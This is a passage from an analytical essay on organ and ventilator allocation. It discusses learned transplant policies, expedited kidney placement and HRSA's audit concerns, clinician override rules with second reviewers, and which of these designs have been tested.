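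Most of the improvement comes from maximising life-years, which does not require a survey. The survey contributes less, but for a loss of 0.1 life-years per heart, the learned policy raises the transplant rate in disadvantaged areas by more than five points and stops hard-to-match patients from losing access. The life-years are projections, so errors in the survival model could make any policy that maximises them look better than it is.

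Hearts would also travel 20% farther than under the current policy. Participants cared little about this, but they were members of academic communities and probably weren't responsible for placing hearts in the middle of the night. Given what happened with lungs, planners should check whether longer journeys would lead staff to bypass the list.

Another weakness of the questions was that one sample comparison offered a difference of 14 percentage points in waiting-list survival, whereas the simulated policies differed by less than half a point. Zilberstein and colleagues deliberately used hypothetical results so that the weights would remain usable when medicine changes, but people might answer differently if they saw the choices actually available. A public body could show people the table above and ask whether they accept the result.

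*A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation* predicts each liver transplant candidate's survival with a margin of uncertainty, and sets explicit thresholds for how confident a prediction must be and how much harm counts as catastrophic. In simulations with US registry data, this produced modest gains in predicted survival over the standard urgency score. The thresholds are easy to audit because they are written down, but somebody still has to choose them.

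Practice still lags behind these proposals. *Beyond generic principles* reports that reviews consistently find machine-learned models predict transplant outcomes better than the older scores, but that the work of turning them into ethically governed allocation systems is still "substantially incomplete".

### Expedited kidney routes with written criteria

The kidney committee's faster route comes closest to a written override rule in organ allocation. Staff would first offer the kidney to patients in certain priority groups. They could then switch to the faster route if the donor had two of the listed traits or the kidney had spent six hours in cold storage. Several hospitals would consider the kidney at once, and filters would skip patients whose hospitals rarely accept such organs. These filters would remove 59% of offers, compared with 27% for the standard filters. OPTN found no sign that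 the new filters disproportionately skipped patients by age, sex, race or antibody level.

In a July 2025 letter, HRSA (2025) objected that the route could become a way to bypass the list that could not be audited. Any kidney would qualify after six hours, whatever its condition, and auditors might not be able to tell when staff had made the first out-of-sequence offer. Transplant centres could also sign up every patient. HRSA added that the plan measured success by how many kidneys were transplanted, with too little attention to how recipients fared years later.

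The two sides disagreed even about whether the log preserves offer times. A member of the network's data committee said that they "get overwritten all the time", while the kidney committee's chair told its members that the log keeps them. Both could be partly right, since the system records electronic offers as they happen but does not capture phone calls, and staff can wait weeks to enter the patients they skipped.

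Requiring electronic offers would close that gap but has drawbacks. A committee member whose programme gets 70% to 80% of its kidneys through open offers explained that the coordinator who reads an electronic offer may refuse a kidney that a surgeon would accept by phone. Another member said that some busy hospitals do not look at an offer until someone calls. Recording calls, or letting staff call only after making an electronic entry, might keep offers fast and still leave evidence of them.

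By April 2026 the network had moved closer to HRSA's position. HRSA (2026) reports that a working group had written a standard definition of an organ offer that requires electronic documentation. Until then the network had consistently tracked offers only for organs that surgeons later transplanted. The group had also drafted a way to audit out-of-sequence allocation.

*Early Impact of a Revised Expedited Kidney Allocation Pathway on Placement Patterns*, by Funk, Rigsby and Adams, describes a written procedure that one procurement organisation, Southwest Transplant Alliance, has tried for hard-to-place kidneys. Staff offer such a kidney first to hard-to-match patients at the top of the list, then to patients at the ten hospitals in the region with the best record of accepting these kidneys, and finally to patients at the ten best nationally. In 2024, under the old procedure, 42% of kidneys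 on the expedited route were transplanted. In the first three months of the new procedure, 49% were, although the transplanted kidneys were of lower quality. The median recipient's position on the list improved from 385 to 95.5.

These results are promising but weak. The organisation evaluated itself, compared a three-month period with a twelve-month one, and gave no significance test for the rise from 42% to 49%. HRSA also issued its directive on out-of-sequence allocation during those three months, which may have changed what staff did. Patients at hospitals outside the chosen ten are still skipped.

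Trials could give better evidence. The OPTN's *Expedited Placement Variance* already allows experimental policies for placing organs faster, and each protocol has to study a specific change. The OPTN's *Accelerated placement of hard-to-place kidneys* describes a protocol for kidneys with a KDPI of 75 or more that would begin before surgeons clamp the donor's vessels, but lists it as pending. HRSA suggested a randomised test of sending offers in batches, with the organ going to the highest-ranked patient who accepts. *Evaluation of Opening Offers Early for Deceased Donor Kidneys* (Kilambi, Barah and colleagues, 2024) simulated different times for opening offers more widely, to look for the best one.

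### Objections to the override rule

A short list of reasons will miss genuine exceptions. For the kidney committee, these included damaged or anatomically abnormal kidneys. One member defended the broad criteria as a way to include them, and argued that any kidney that has not been accepted after six hours in cold storage is hard to place, whatever its traits. Only 48% of the kidneys that staff placed out of sequence in 2024 would have met the proposed criteria, compared with 33% of all transplanted kidneys. These figures cannot show whether staff had good reasons that the list misses or whether many of their departures from the sequence were unnecessary.

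The override rule can allow for surprises through its third reason, a clinical fact that the model does not use. This reason could become the new "other, specify", so hospitals should count such cases separately and add common ones to the model or the list. In *AOOS Reflects an Opportunity for Better, Inclusive, Policy-Making*, a reply to a defence of out-of-sequence allocation, Ladin and Kulkarni agree that the system should use more organs but also want fair procedures.

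Speed is a more serious problem for ventilators. Critics quoted in the National Academy of Medicine paper thought formal triage teams were too restrictive for fast-changing conditions and the planned appeals were unachievable. The rule reduces the burden by requiring review only when an override would displace someone. If a ventilator is free, doctors use it and correct the data later. If a second reviewer cannot respond within the time the protocol allows, the ranking stands. Some patients with a valid correction will lose their place this way, so a region should keep reviewers on call for several hospitals. The Seattle teams needed under two minutes per patient, but they had the facts on one page and did not have to verify them.

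Doctors also lose some professional freedom. The kidney committee preserved part of it by leaving patients and their doctors to decide who should accept a difficult kidney. Similarly, the override rule lets a doctor diagnose, advise and challenge an estimate, but not choose between Iris and Jack based on personal values. Freedom to treat one's own patient has never clearly included a right to decide what another doctor's patient must give up. A clinician who cannot in good conscience remove a ventilator should still be able to hand the task to a colleague.

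The reviewers may defer to the model. They could write down their own estimate before seeing the model's, but the pathologists who did this still abandoned some correct judgments afterwards. Checking whether a lung reading is old is a narrower task than judging whether an estimate of 60% is right, and it may be easier to do well. A hospital can test how well reviewers do by putting known errors into practice cases and counting how many they catch and how many correct rankings they overturn.

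Reviewers and families also need to see which facts produced an estimate. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that a theory of justice concerned only with outcomes may accept an accurate model that nobody can explain, while procedural fairness requires an explanation. The override rule depends on people seeing these facts, since nobody can report a wrong input without knowing what the inputs were. The neural network that Zilberstein and colleagues trained for heart transplants would need a record of the inputs behind its estimates before it could satisfy Jack's family.

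### Which elements have been tested

No hospital or organ network has tried any of the three designs in full. The table separates the parts supported by some evidence from those that are only proposals.

| Element | Closest test | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Survival model with bands | Records of past patients | Use in a real ventilator shortage |
| Quick review by a triage team | Simulation with Seattle records | Whether a team improves on a good model |
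| Model for beds on busy days | Before-and-after study of emergency triage | Whether estimates of benefit save lives |
| Outcomes first, then weights | US lung score since 2023 | A randomised comparison |
| Weights learned from choices between systems | 26 people and a simulation for hearts | Any use with patients |
| Written criteria for faster placement | Three months at one procurement organisation | A national route |
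| One lottery at registration | Mathematical analysis | Any use with patients |
| Fixed reasons, named displaced patient and second reviewer | None | The whole combination |
| Audit by group and outcome | Research on past kidney allocation | Whether audits change what staff do |

Hospitals could test the override rule without waiting for a shortage. Reviewers would receive paired records of past patients, some of them altered, and decide which corrections to accept. Because doctors had put both patients in each pair on ventilators, the hospital would know who survived.
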